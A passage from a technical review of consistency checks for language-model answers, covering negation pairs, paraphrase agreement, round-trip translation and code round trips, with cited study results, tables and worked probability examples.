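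A training experiment in the same study shows that such failures are only loosely tied to the accuracy of the original answers. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to change its answer under negation. On factual questions of the kind used in training, the share of correct answers that it contradicted by repeating them under negation fell from 42% to 3%. Its accuracy on the original questions barely changed, going from 21.9% to 22.1%.

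Small differences in wording can even reverse what failing the check means. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short yes/no problems, such as whether someone who "must" be at a party will probably be there. The models were right about 69% of the time when asked whether the conclusion was correct or valid, 52.3% when asked whether it was "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". Putting these averages into the same formula gives the following results.

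| Wording of the opposite | Original right after a pass | Original right after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it incorrect that …?" or "Is it invalid …?" | 71% | 67% |
| "Is it not correct that …?" or "Is it not valid …?" | 53% | 81% |

With the second wording, a failed check is evidence in favor of the original answer. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the models may take "Is it not correct that …?" as a request for agreement, in which case two yeses are not a contradiction. The figures are averages over 29 very different models, so a given model may not show the reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much larger gap between the two wordings than the average, at 78.5% against 17.5%.

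Removing the word "not" doesn't solve the problem either. Most of the failures Imel and Qi found came from pairs without any negation, such as "red" and "blue". Explicit negations made the misses larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen's first-token readout did slightly worse with "one of the other two" than with "not X".

Some models lean toward yes or no whatever the question is. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-0.6B was right on 99.7% of the plain questions whose correct answer was yes and 3.0% of those whose correct answer was no. Gemma 4 E2B leaned toward no, and was right on 45.0% of the yes questions and 99.3% of the no questions. A model that says yes to everything fails every negation check, so its failures can't be used to tell which answers are right.

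Suppose a model has a milder lean toward yes, saying yes to 95% of true statements and 40% of false ones. Suppose also that half of the claims it sees are true, and that its two replies are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. A yes is then right 70% of the time. If the model also says no to the negation, the yes is right 97% of the time. If it says yes to both, the claim is true with probability 50%, because two yeses are equally likely for a true claim (0.95 × 0.40) and a false one (0.40 × 0.95). The replies cancel out, so the probability is the same as before the model answered. If 80% of the claims in some setting are true, a yes that fails the check is still right 80% of the time. Such a contradiction is a reason to disregard both replies, but the original answer is more likely wrong than right only if most such claims are false.

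The lean can also depend on whether the claim is true. Imel and Qi tested Qwen3-4B on a small sample of 48 real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. The model's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.35 on average when the fact-checkers had supported the claim, and to 1.02 when they had refuted it.

The way a probability is read out of the model can also produce failures. With the same weights and questions, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs under the first-token readout but in only 10 under the verbalized one. The two readouts were biased in opposite directions, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average under the first and 1.05 under the second. Verbalized probabilities are also coarse, and 70% of Qwen's were either 0.05 or 0.95. Many failures therefore come from the readout method, and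 a threshold that suits one readout will not suit the other. Someone with many pairs from one system could reduce the problem by comparing each sum with that system's usual sum instead of with 1.

### Averaging the two answers

If neither reply is clearly better, one option is to combine them. Imel and Qi turn the probability of the opposite, q₁, into a second estimate for the original claim, 1 − q₁, and average it with the first estimate, q₀:

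R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2

R and 1 − R are the nearest coherent pair from the previous section. If a model gives a claim 0.8 and its opposite 0.4, its two estimates for the claim are 0.8 and 0.6, and R is their average, 0.7. Whenever the two estimates differ, R has a lower squared error than the average of their squared errors, whether or not the claim is true. But averaging can still make the original answer worse. If the claim is true, 0.8 was better than 0.7.

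That happened in two of the three models when Imel and Qi simulated eight copies of a model exchanging probabilities for five rounds, with evidence in the prompt. They used six of their two-outcome worlds. The table gives the final squared error. Always reporting 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Model | Original wording | Opposite wording | Mean of the two | Averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
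| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

Each reply in the simulation becomes part of the next round's questions, so the guarantee for a single pair no longer applies. For every model, the averaged answers still had a lower error than the mean error of the two wordings, but they beat the better wording only for Gemma, which did about equally badly with both. Qwen and Llama did much better with the original wording, and averaging in the answers to the opposite wording roughly doubled their error. A user without an answer key can't tell which case applies.

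Imel and Qi also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. Presenting the evidence as prose instead of structured data reduced Qwen's misses but made the model less accurate on the opposite wording. Adding a reminder that the two probabilities must sum to 1 helped Gemma but increased Qwen's misses by about 0.1 when there was no evidence.

### A test on single answers

These studies mostly measure how often models contradict themselves separately from how accurate they are. MetaQA, the tool by Yang and colleagues described earlier, uses negations to judge individual answers, and its developers compared its verdicts with an answer key. The model first answers in a short, complete sentence that can be restated and negated. It then judges each restatement and each negation in a separate prompt, replying "yes", "no" or "not sure". Every rejected restatement or accepted negation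 scores 1, every "not sure" scores 0.5, and all other replies score 0. MetaQA flags the answer as an error if the average score is at least 0.5.

One test question was what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. The model gave the popular wrong answer, about 10%. SelfCheckGPT, the comparison method based on repeated sampling, gave this answer an error score of only 0.2 because the model kept repeating it. MetaQA gave it a score of 0.75. When the model judged restatements of its own answer one by one, it rejected all of them.

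Yang and colleagues ran both methods on 1,582 questions from three sets, covering common misconceptions, questions that combine several facts, and current events. On GPT-4o, MetaQA had an average F1 score of 0.584 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT. Its precision was 0.70 against 0.63, and its recall was 0.50 against 0.31. GPT-4o was wrong on about 21% of questions, averaged over the three sets, so an answer that MetaQA flagged was more than three times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Across the four models in the study, MetaQA's advantage in F1 ranged from 0.154 to 0.368, and MetaQA stayed ahead at most other flagging thresholds. MetaQA used about 15 times as many tokens as a plain answer, slightly fewer than SelfCheckGPT.

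This is much better than the near-useless check in the Llama-3.1 calculation. One likely reason is that half of the method uses restatements, which require the model to recognize a true sentence without any "not". MetaQA also combines several replies, so one misread sentence has less influence. However, the study scores restatements and negations together, so it doesn't show how much the negations contribute.

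The model sometimes got the negations wrong. For the brain question, one of its supposed negations was that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which restates the original claim. The model correctly judged that sentence to be false, but because MetaQA treated it as a negation, the judgment counted in favor of the wrong answer.

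## Rewording the question: stability under paraphrase

Rewording a question without changing its answer avoids the trouble that models have with "not", and it also works on open questions, which have no single opposite. If a model names one city in reply to "Where was she born?" and another in reply to "What is her place of birth?", at least one reply is wrong. It is hard to choose how much to reword, because models tend to repeat their errors after a light rewording, and a heavy one can turn into a different question.

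### From rewordings to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write several rewordings, normally with a language model.
2. Throw out any that no longer ask the same thing.
3. Put each remaining one to the model in a new conversation.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
5. Compute the share of pairs of answers that agree.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took particular care over the first two steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and a filter dropped any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since a near copy tests very little. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model, trained to tell whether one sentence implies another, had to find that the original and the rewording implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs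 and confirmed that both questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions. The researchers also turned off randomness in the answers, so that any change came from the wording.

Grouping answers is trivial when they are multiple-choice letters but harder when they are phrases. Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, compared "politician" with "german politician" using a model that scores how strongly one text implies another. The score was 0.075 in one direction and 0.588 in the other. For answers this short, they preferred a similarity score that is the same in both directions, which was 0.70 for this pair.

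The last step is a simple count. K answers form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and

pair agreement = pairs that give the same answer / (K(K − 1)/2).

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, use this score mainly to estimate how hard a problem is for other models, and they lay out one case in full. The model is Qwen3-8B, and the problem concerns a complex number z that satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31. There are five options, and the correct one is E. Qwen answered the original correctly. Its answers to seven altered versions were:

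| Change to the problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Reworded the opening | E |
| Put the equation before the question | A |
| Wrote the same equation in equivalent notation | E |
| Split the problem into headed sections | A |
| Turned it into a dialogue between Alice and Bob | None |
| Set out the options as a table | A |
| Translated it into Chinese | None |

"None" means the grading program could not find a valid answer in the reply. The two Es make one agreeing pair and the three As make three. A missing answer never counts as a match, so 4 of the 21 pairs agree and the score is 0.19.

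Anyone using this score to flag errors would have flagged a correct answer. Taking the most common answer would have been worse, because it would have replaced the correct answer, E, with A. Two missing answers, which have little to do with mathematics, also halved the score. Without them, 4 of 10 pairs agree. The low score did have some basis, though, since three quarters of the models in Bao and colleagues' reference group got this problem wrong.

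Pair agreement is also a weak test of any one answer, because it describes the whole set of replies. If six of the seven versions had produced A and only one had produced E, the model's original answer, pair agreement would still be 15/21, or 0.71. A better test of a particular answer is to count how many rewordings reproduce it, which in the real case is two of seven.

### Does agreement go with being right?

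*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024), an early test, gave an encouraging but mixed result. Yang, Chen and Pitas tested Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. They tried four kinds of rewording: swapping in synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rebuilding the sentence entirely, and adding detail. For each question they drew ten rewordings, took the most common answer as the final one, and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence score.

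On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Mistral-7B's AUROC was 0.847 with expanded questions, compared with 0.741 using the model's own output probabilities for the original question. But accuracy fell from 0.742 for the answer to the original question to 0.602 for the most common answer to the expanded questions.

The two AUROC figures therefore come from ranking different sets of answers. The lower figure is for replies to the original wording, and the higher one is for a set of replies with many more errors, some of which the rewording itself probably caused. Those errors may be easy to spot, since a confusing rewording is likely to make the replies vary. The researchers compared rewording with output probabilities on nine combinations of model and question set. With rewording, AUROC was higher in all nine, accuracy was lower in eight, and the Brier score, a squared-error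 penalty that counts both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, was worse in seven. A user could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to score it, but these comparisons don't show how well that would work.

Yang, Chen and Pitas also offer an explanation of why counting answers should work. Before it answers, a model computes a score for every option. Let m be the top option A's lead over the runner-up, B. If these are the only two options, the model's probability for A is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With randomness turned off, though, the model answers A whenever m is positive, however large or small, so the user never learns the probability.

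Rewording the question can recover the hidden probability. Each rewording shifts the lead m by a random amount ε, and the model answers A if m + ε is above zero. Suppose ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, with mean 0 and scale 1. The chance that m + ε is above zero is then exactly 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the share of rewordings that produce A equals the hidden probability.

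The result depends on that scale of 1. Suppose the hidden probability of A is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the rewordings shift the lead only half as much, 94% of them will produce A, and the model will look surer than it is. If they shift it twice as much, only 67% will. The researchers compared the shifts they observed with the logistic curve and found that the two were often close. Their proof covers only two options, although they expect it to hold roughly when two options are far ahead of the rest. Even a perfect match would recover only the model's own probability, so a model that gives 0.95 to a false answer would repeat it in 95% of rewordings.

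A newer test suggests that rewordings work better combined with output probabilities than alone. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) took 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, and wrote each as a statement in five ways. A model's answer was the candidate that made the statement most probable. They calculated confidence in three ways, using the probability from a single wording, the share of the five wordings that gave the same answer, and that share weighted by the probabilities. The table gives Brier scores for three of the models. Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25.

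| Model | One wording's probability | Share of wordings | Share weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

The weighted share did best for every model in the study. Counting alone barely helped Qwen, and for the tiny OPT model it did worse than a constant guess. The comparison may make the weighted share look better than it is, because when the five wordings disagreed, the researchers graded the answer with the lowest probability. That answer is often wrong, and a wrong answer given with low confidence receives only a small penalty under this score.

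Rabinovich and colleagues asked more directly whether agreement predicts that a particular answer is right. They built a set of 14,267 factual questions, each with 3 to 10 rewordings from templates that they wrote by hand, which made 118,643 questions in all. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether a language model would answer each original question correctly. It used four pieces of information:

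- how similar the answers to the rewordings were
- how similar ten repeated samples of the original answer were
- how often people view the Wikipedia page of the question's subject
- the category of question, such as capitals or film directors

Agreement across rewordings was associated with correct answers, and the four predictors together did much better than the baselines. Because the prediction combines all four, this result doesn't measure how much rewording alone contributes.

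Consistency and accuracy both depend heavily on the category of question. Questions about colors and sports have few plausible answers, so models tend to be both consistent and correct on them, while they tend to do worse on both measures for questions about authors and directors. Some of the link between agreement and accuracy therefore reflects the type of question. Religion was an exception, with answers that were highly consistent but often wrong. The factor of k in the earlier derivation would suggest this result, since two wrong answers match more easily when there are few to choose from.

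More recently, Wu and colleagues used agreement among rewordings as a baseline for their own method, which adds a harmless sentence. The table shows this baseline's AUROC, averaged over 16 models, next to that of repeated sampling.

| Task | Rewordings | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| Writing code | 0.778 | 0.812 |
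| Short factual questions | 0.773 | 0.792 |
| Common sense | 0.634 | 0.643 |
| High-school statistics | 0.547 | 0.577 |

Agreement among rewordings helps predict whether an answer is correct on the first four tasks, but it is close to guessing on statistics. On every task, it ranks answers slightly less well than agreement among repeats of the same question. The agreement score is also a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct on tasks where models are usually wrong. The average gap between the score and actual accuracy was 0.41 on the short factual questions, compared with 0.16 on arithmetic.

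### False alarms on correct answers

Models often change their answers when a question is reworded, even when their average accuracy hardly changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of the models it covers chose the same option for every paraphrase of a question. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Accuracy typically differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the original and the other wordings. But for up to 23% of questions, the original wording gave a different result from the majority of wordings, and for up to 47%, at least two wordings gave different results. The result was the numerical answer for mathematics problems but only a grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for factual questions. Two different wrong answers to a factual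 question therefore counted as agreement, so comparing the answers themselves would show more conflict.

In much of that conflict, the original answer was right. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. All 13 models scored lower on average across all wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The original problems may have been in the models' training data, or some rewordings may have lost a detail. If GPT-4.1 were 89.7% accurate on a single rewording, its errors on the two versions were independent, and two wrong answers never matched, an original answer that the rewording contradicts would still be right 62% of the time. A contradiction would be a useful flag, because it would raise the chance that the original answer is wrong from 6% to 38%, but most flags would be false alarms.

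Worse rates are possible. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make another model answer it wrongly. They used only questions that the other model had answered correctly, and counted a failure only if an AI judge agreed that the rewording was equivalent. On a set of simple factual questions, the larger of their two rewriters turned 9.9% of GPT-5's correct answers wrong with one rewording, and 26.0% with at least one of five. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 39.8% and 51.4%. Ordinary rewordings should do less damage, since these came from a system rewarded for causing errors. But any check that fails an answer after a single contradiction will reject more correct answers with each rewording it adds. Scoring an answer by the share of rewordings that agree does not have the same problem.

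### The TruthfulQA results

The main evidence against the check comes from Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), who concluded in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* that consistency and accuracy are not correlated. They wrote 3,962 rewordings of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

In their comparison of four OPT models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the largest was the most consistent and the least accurate. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-3 was both more consistent and more accurate than any of them. These comparisons don't show whether a given model's consistent answers are more likely to be right than its inconsistent ones.

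The rest of the evidence concerns answers from a single model. Raj and colleagues correlated several consistency scores with two accuracy scores for OPT-2.7B. The consistency score closest to human judgment measured whether the answers implied one another. Its correlations with accuracy were −0.25 and −0.22, so the more consistent answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

The model is weak, and the questions were chosen because they invite a shared mistake. If it gets most rewordings wrong in the same way, then by the earlier derivation, passing the consistency check should be evidence that an answer is wrong. The grading was also rough. Both accuracy scores measure how closely an answer resembles reference answers, and the correlation between them was only 0.48. That much noise would hide a modest link between consistency and accuracy.

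Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, repeated the work with more models and again called the two properties independent. Their data are less clear-cut. They measured the consistency of all answers to reworded questions and then of accurate answers only, in percent:

| Model | All answers | Accurate answers only |
|---|---|---|
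| OPT-6.7B | 24.4 | 19.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 60.4 |

Accurate answers were more consistent than average for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and less consistent for OPT-6.7B and Flan-T5. Llama 2 13B had slightly higher accuracy scores than text-davinci-003, yet its accurate answers were hardly more consistent than its answers in general, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. For the same model, the consistency score that best matched human judgment had a correlation of 0.44 with one of the two accuracy scores and 0.11 with the other. The two accuracy scores measure the same thing but had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other, so it is hard to call 0.44 an absence of correlation.

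TruthfulQA therefore shows that agreement among rewordings can fail to indicate whether an individual answer is correct, at least for weak models on questions that attract misconceptions. It does not overturn the positive results on ordinary factual questions and arithmetic.

### When the rewording changes the question

A model can give two different answers and be right both times if the rewording changes the question. Rabinovich and colleagues wrote their templates by hand because automatic tools produced pairs like "Who is the composer of 'Perfect'?" and "Who is the vocalist of 'Perfect'?" Longer rewordings change the meaning more subtly. In the study by Yang, Chen and Pitas, one original question was which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options included saliva in the mouth, enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. The expanded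 version added the phrase "through enzyme secretion", which points toward the two options that contain the word "enzymes", although digestion starts with saliva.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured how much this can matter in systems that search documents before answering. The study used Llama-3.1-70B to reword questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several documents. In one version of the test, the rewriter also saw the correct answer and was told that every rewording must lead to it. The table shows the share of the answering model's replies that exactly matched the correct answer.

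| Questions | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 37.0% |
| Rewordings written with the known answer | 36.4% |
| Rewordings written without it | 27.4% |

In one case, the original question asked for a person's nationality, and the correct answer was American. Without the answer, the rewriter asked about the person's ethnic background instead. Giving the rewriter the correct answer fixed such cases, and the researchers saw none in which the rewritten question revealed it. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't do this. Giving the rewriter the model's own answer wouldn't solve the problem, because if that answer is wrong, the rewriter might change the question's meaning to fit it.

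A better rewriter helps, but a cautious one produces less varied rewordings. Yu and colleagues measured how often several models kept the meaning of TruthfulQA questions when rewording them, and how much the rewordings differed from one another (higher scores mean more variety).

| Rewriter | Kept the meaning | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |

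Qwen3-8B rarely changed a question's meaning because it stayed close to the original text, so checking an answer against its rewordings does little more than repeat the question. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning almost as often with far more varied wording, so large models can now avoid most of the trade-off between keeping the meaning and varying the wording. Even so, if each rewording has a 5% chance of asking something different, about 23% of questions will have at least one bad rewording among five. One different answer among seven lowers the pair-agreement score from 1 to 0.71.

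Systems that search can also contradict themselves because the wording changes what they find. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems* found that for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the documents retrieved for two rewordings of a question overlapped by only 32.5% on average. An AI judge found the answers consistent in 77.8% of comparisons, and in 88.5% when the model received the same documents each time. For such a system, a failed consistency check may reflect the search more than what the model knows, and holding the documents fixed separates the two.

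### How many errors come from the wording

Rewording can expose an error only if the error depends on the wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out how to measure that share once somebody has graded a batch of answers. They put all rewordings of one problem into a bucket. Let θ be the share of a bucket that the model gets right, and A its accuracy over all buckets. *Paraphrastic consistency*, P_C, is the chance that two rewordings from the same bucket are both right or both wrong:

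P_C = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ).

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the variation in correctness within buckets, where only the wording differs. The total variation is A(1 − A). Dividing the first by the second gives the proportion that wording accounts for. This proportion is 0 if the answers in each bucket are all right or all wrong, and 1 if every bucket has the same accuracy.

Suppose three models each answer five yes/no problems in five wordings and get 80% right. The last two columns come from applying the reasoning about negation pairs to two rewordings of the same problem.

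| Right answers per bucket | P_C | Variation due to wording | Accuracy after a pass | Wrong answers that one rewording exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 0.81 | 60% | 87% | 48% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.68 | 100% | 94% | 80% |

As with the negation pairs, a pass is the weakest evidence of correctness for the most consistent model. On yes/no questions, the share of wrong answers that a single rewording exposes equals the share of wrong answers due to wording multiplied by accuracy, which is 60% × 0.8 = 48% in the middle row. Someone with a graded sample can therefore estimate what share of wrong answers the check would catch before relying on it for ungraded answers.

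On yes/no questions, P_C is the pass rate, so anyone can compute it without an answer key. Calculating the proportion due to wording also requires the accuracy.

To apply the measure to real models, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 problems with two possible answers. In some problems, the model must decide whether a new piece of information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, and in others, which of two explanations is more plausible. They checked every rewording by hand, so few are likely to have changed a problem's meaning. Models were much more consistent when they had first trained on large amounts of general text, but further training on the task itself did not produce a similar gain. No model combined high accuracy with high consistency, so some of every model's errors depended on how the problem was worded.

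## There and back again: round trips in translation, code and question writing

In a round trip, the model does a task and then reverses it, whereas a reworded question gives it the same task again. The *forward step* produces the output to be checked, such as a French translation of an English sentence. The *backward step* turns that output back into the form of the input, and the *comparison* measures how closely the result matches the original.

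The method appeals to people who cannot judge a translation directly, since someone who reads no French can still compare two English sentences. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, has a model translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages. The model then translates them back in a separate request, so that it cannot see and copy the original. AI judges compare the two English versions, which they do more reliably than they judge text in languages with little training data.

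But the comparison never involves the French sentence. It gives one score for two translations, and *M-GATE* lists this as a limitation.

### Two steps, one score

Let f be the probability that the forward output is right. If it is right, the backward step recovers the original meaning with probability b. If it is wrong, the backward step still produces the original with probability c, which hides the error. As with negation pairs, a pass multiplies the odds that the forward output is right by b/c, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − b)/(1 − c). The table shows three backward steps for a model whose forward output is right 80% of the time.

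| Backward step | b | c | Right after a pass | Right after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, seldom hides errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% | 31% |
| Accurate, often hides errors | 0.9 | 0.7 | 84% | 57% |
| Weak, seldom hides errors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 95% | 69% |

In the second row, outputs that pass the check are correct only slightly more often than the original 80%. In the third row, 58% of all outputs fail the check, but more than two thirds of those are correct.

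An ordinary test of translation quality does not measure c. If a system learns to guess the likely original text, it can get better at translating while getting worse at checking translations.

### A wrong translation that comes back perfect

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave an example of a hidden error from Babelfish, a free online translator of the time.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
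| English original | tit for tat |
| Forward, into Portuguese | melharuco para o tat |
| Backward, into English | tit for tat |

The Portuguese is meaningless. "Melharuco" is a bird, "para o" means "for the", and "tat" is the English word, which Babelfish copied. Translating back into English reverses both mistakes, because "melharuco" becomes "tit" and "tat" stays as it is. Anyone who compared only the two English phrases would judge the translation perfect.

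Somers also showed that a good translation can fail a round trip because of errors in the backward step. Babelfish turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that he found quite acceptable, apart from a possible mistake of grammatical gender, but then translated it back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

Such cases might average out over a longer text, so Somers tested whether round trips could at least identify good systems. He translated four texts of about 100 sentences there and back with each of five online systems. He scored the results with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference text. Across the 20 combinations of text and system, the correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.04. When he compared three easy texts with three hard ones on a single system,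 it was −0.31.

Round-trip scores were often higher than forward scores, and the gap was largest where the forward translation was worst. Somers explained that when the systems of the time could not analyze a sentence, they translated it word by word, and the backward step then recovered most of the original words. One round-trip output began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It still had a BLEU score of 0.59, because about two thirds of the original words came back.

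Somers suspected that the scoring was part of the problem, because BLEU rewards matching words whether or not they make sense. Another word-matching score gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 in the two experiments, but he considered 0.61 far too weak to be useful. His verdict therefore applies to round trips scored by word matching.

### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking sentences

BLEU can also give a low score to a successful round trip. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which was translated into German and came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." A word-matching score ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997, while a score that compares meaning ranked it 1,001st.

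Moon and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison on human-rated translations from a 2019 competition. The table shows how well the round-trip scores matched the human ratings, averaged over language pairs.

| What the scores had to rank | Word matching | Comparison of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Systems translating into English | 0.596 | 0.790 |
| Systems translating out of English | 0.221 | 0.654 |
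| Single sentences translated into English | 0.047 | 0.118 |
| Single sentences translated out of English | 0.085 | 0.268 |

Comparing meaning helped everywhere, but the scores for single sentences stayed low. These scores are also on a different scale from the scores for systems. Each is the share of human-ranked translation pairs that the round trip put in the right order, minus the share it put in the wrong order. A score of 0.118 therefore means that the round trip ordered about 56% of pairs as people did, and 0.268 means about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

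The contrast is clearest for English to German. Round trips ranked 22 systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.951, but ordered only about 60% of pairs of single translations correctly. A system's score is an average over many sentences, so hidden errors and false alarms largely cancel out if they affect all systems about equally, but they don't cancel out when someone has only one sentence. Single sentences are hard to rank in any case. Even BLEU with a human reference translation scored only 0.223 into English and 0.368 out of it.

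The choice of backward system mattered less than Somers's examples suggest, at least for ranking translation systems. When any of four strong systems translated back from German, the comparison of meaning correlated with human ratings at 0.934 to 0.956. With an undertrained system, the correlation fell to 0.789. Moon and colleagues also noticed that a backward system can hide errors. If the forward step shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", a backward system trained on news may restore the full name.

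*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) also found that round trips rank recent language models well. It tested three models, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. Their round-trip scores in seven languages had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, where users vote on models' answers. With only six versions to rank, that means the two rankings differed by one swap of neighbors. Two popular multilingual tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, had correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 with the same ratings.

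The full benchmark translates 200 English texts through chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back to English. An AI judge deducts 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, depending on its severity, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of widely used languages and 59.2% on chains that include languages such as Quechua and Amharic. When a text fails, at least one of the five translations went wrong, but the score doesn't identify which.

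Skorobogat and colleagues also tested Somers's objection on 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading sentence structures. Models passed less often on these, but their ranking was much the same as on the main benchmark. The researchers read the intermediate translations and found that strong models often kept awkward phrases awkward when translating back, because the instructions asked for a faithful translation. In the notation above, that is a low c, which would make a pass better evidence than it was in 2005. But they did not report how often a wrong translation still passed, and a ranking of models can be accurate even if this happens fairly often.

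### Round trips on single translations

Hidden errors remain common when the backward system has learned the subject too well. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) studied one manufacturer's operator manuals for farm machinery, which are published in up to 26 languages. He planted one error in each test passage, in 24 languages. The errors changed a number or unit, replaced a word with its opposite, removed a negation or condition, or weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should". A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the passages back into English, before and after training on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

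After training, the model scored higher on translation quality but hid many planted errors that it had previously left visible. It hid weakened obligations most often. Suppose the German version of a manual recommends a machine weight that the English version requires. If the model translates the German back into English with "must", an English-speaking engineer who compares the two English texts finds no difference. This probably happened because manuals share text. In the two manuals that Oksanen used for testing, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model had already seen the correct English for those passages.

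Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation side by side and report differences. This checker found most of the planted errors, although it did poorly on changed units. Because it compares the two texts directly, no back-translation can repair an error before the comparison.

People may also put too much trust in a good round trip. Oksanen cites an experiment with 52 users in which back-translation raised their confidence in their translations but did not improve the translations. Other experiments he cites are more favorable. In one with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. In another, back-translation helped English speakers decide whether Spanish translations were fit to share, and it improved their decisions more than three other kinds of feedback did.

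The most direct evidence about single translations comes from *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026). Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English. Metzger then tested which signals could direct a human expert to the bad translations. One signal was a round trip, in which a model translated the English back into Pali. It was only a secondary help in finding errors.

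The same was true of how much the three translations of a passage differed. A panel of stronger models that read the Pali and the English directly did best. Reviewing the 10% of translations that it rated worst caught 81.6% of major errors. Most of the error labels came from language models that could also consult a human translation, and this could favor the panel because it consists of language models too. But the panel's scores were still the best signal on 500 translations that Metzger judged himself. A panel of models no stronger than the translators did clearly worse.

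### Describing code and rebuilding it

Round trips in code have a more exact comparison, because a computer can run the original program and the rebuilt one. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, use the following procedure:

1. Choose a piece of working code that has tests.
2. Ask the model to describe it in at most 128 characters.
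3. Delete the code and leave the description in its place as a comment.
4. Ask the model to write code that does what the comment asks.
5. Run the tests.

*Round-trip correctness* is the share of rebuilt versions that pass:

RTC(x) = (1 / (N_f × N_b)) × Σ sim(x̂, x).

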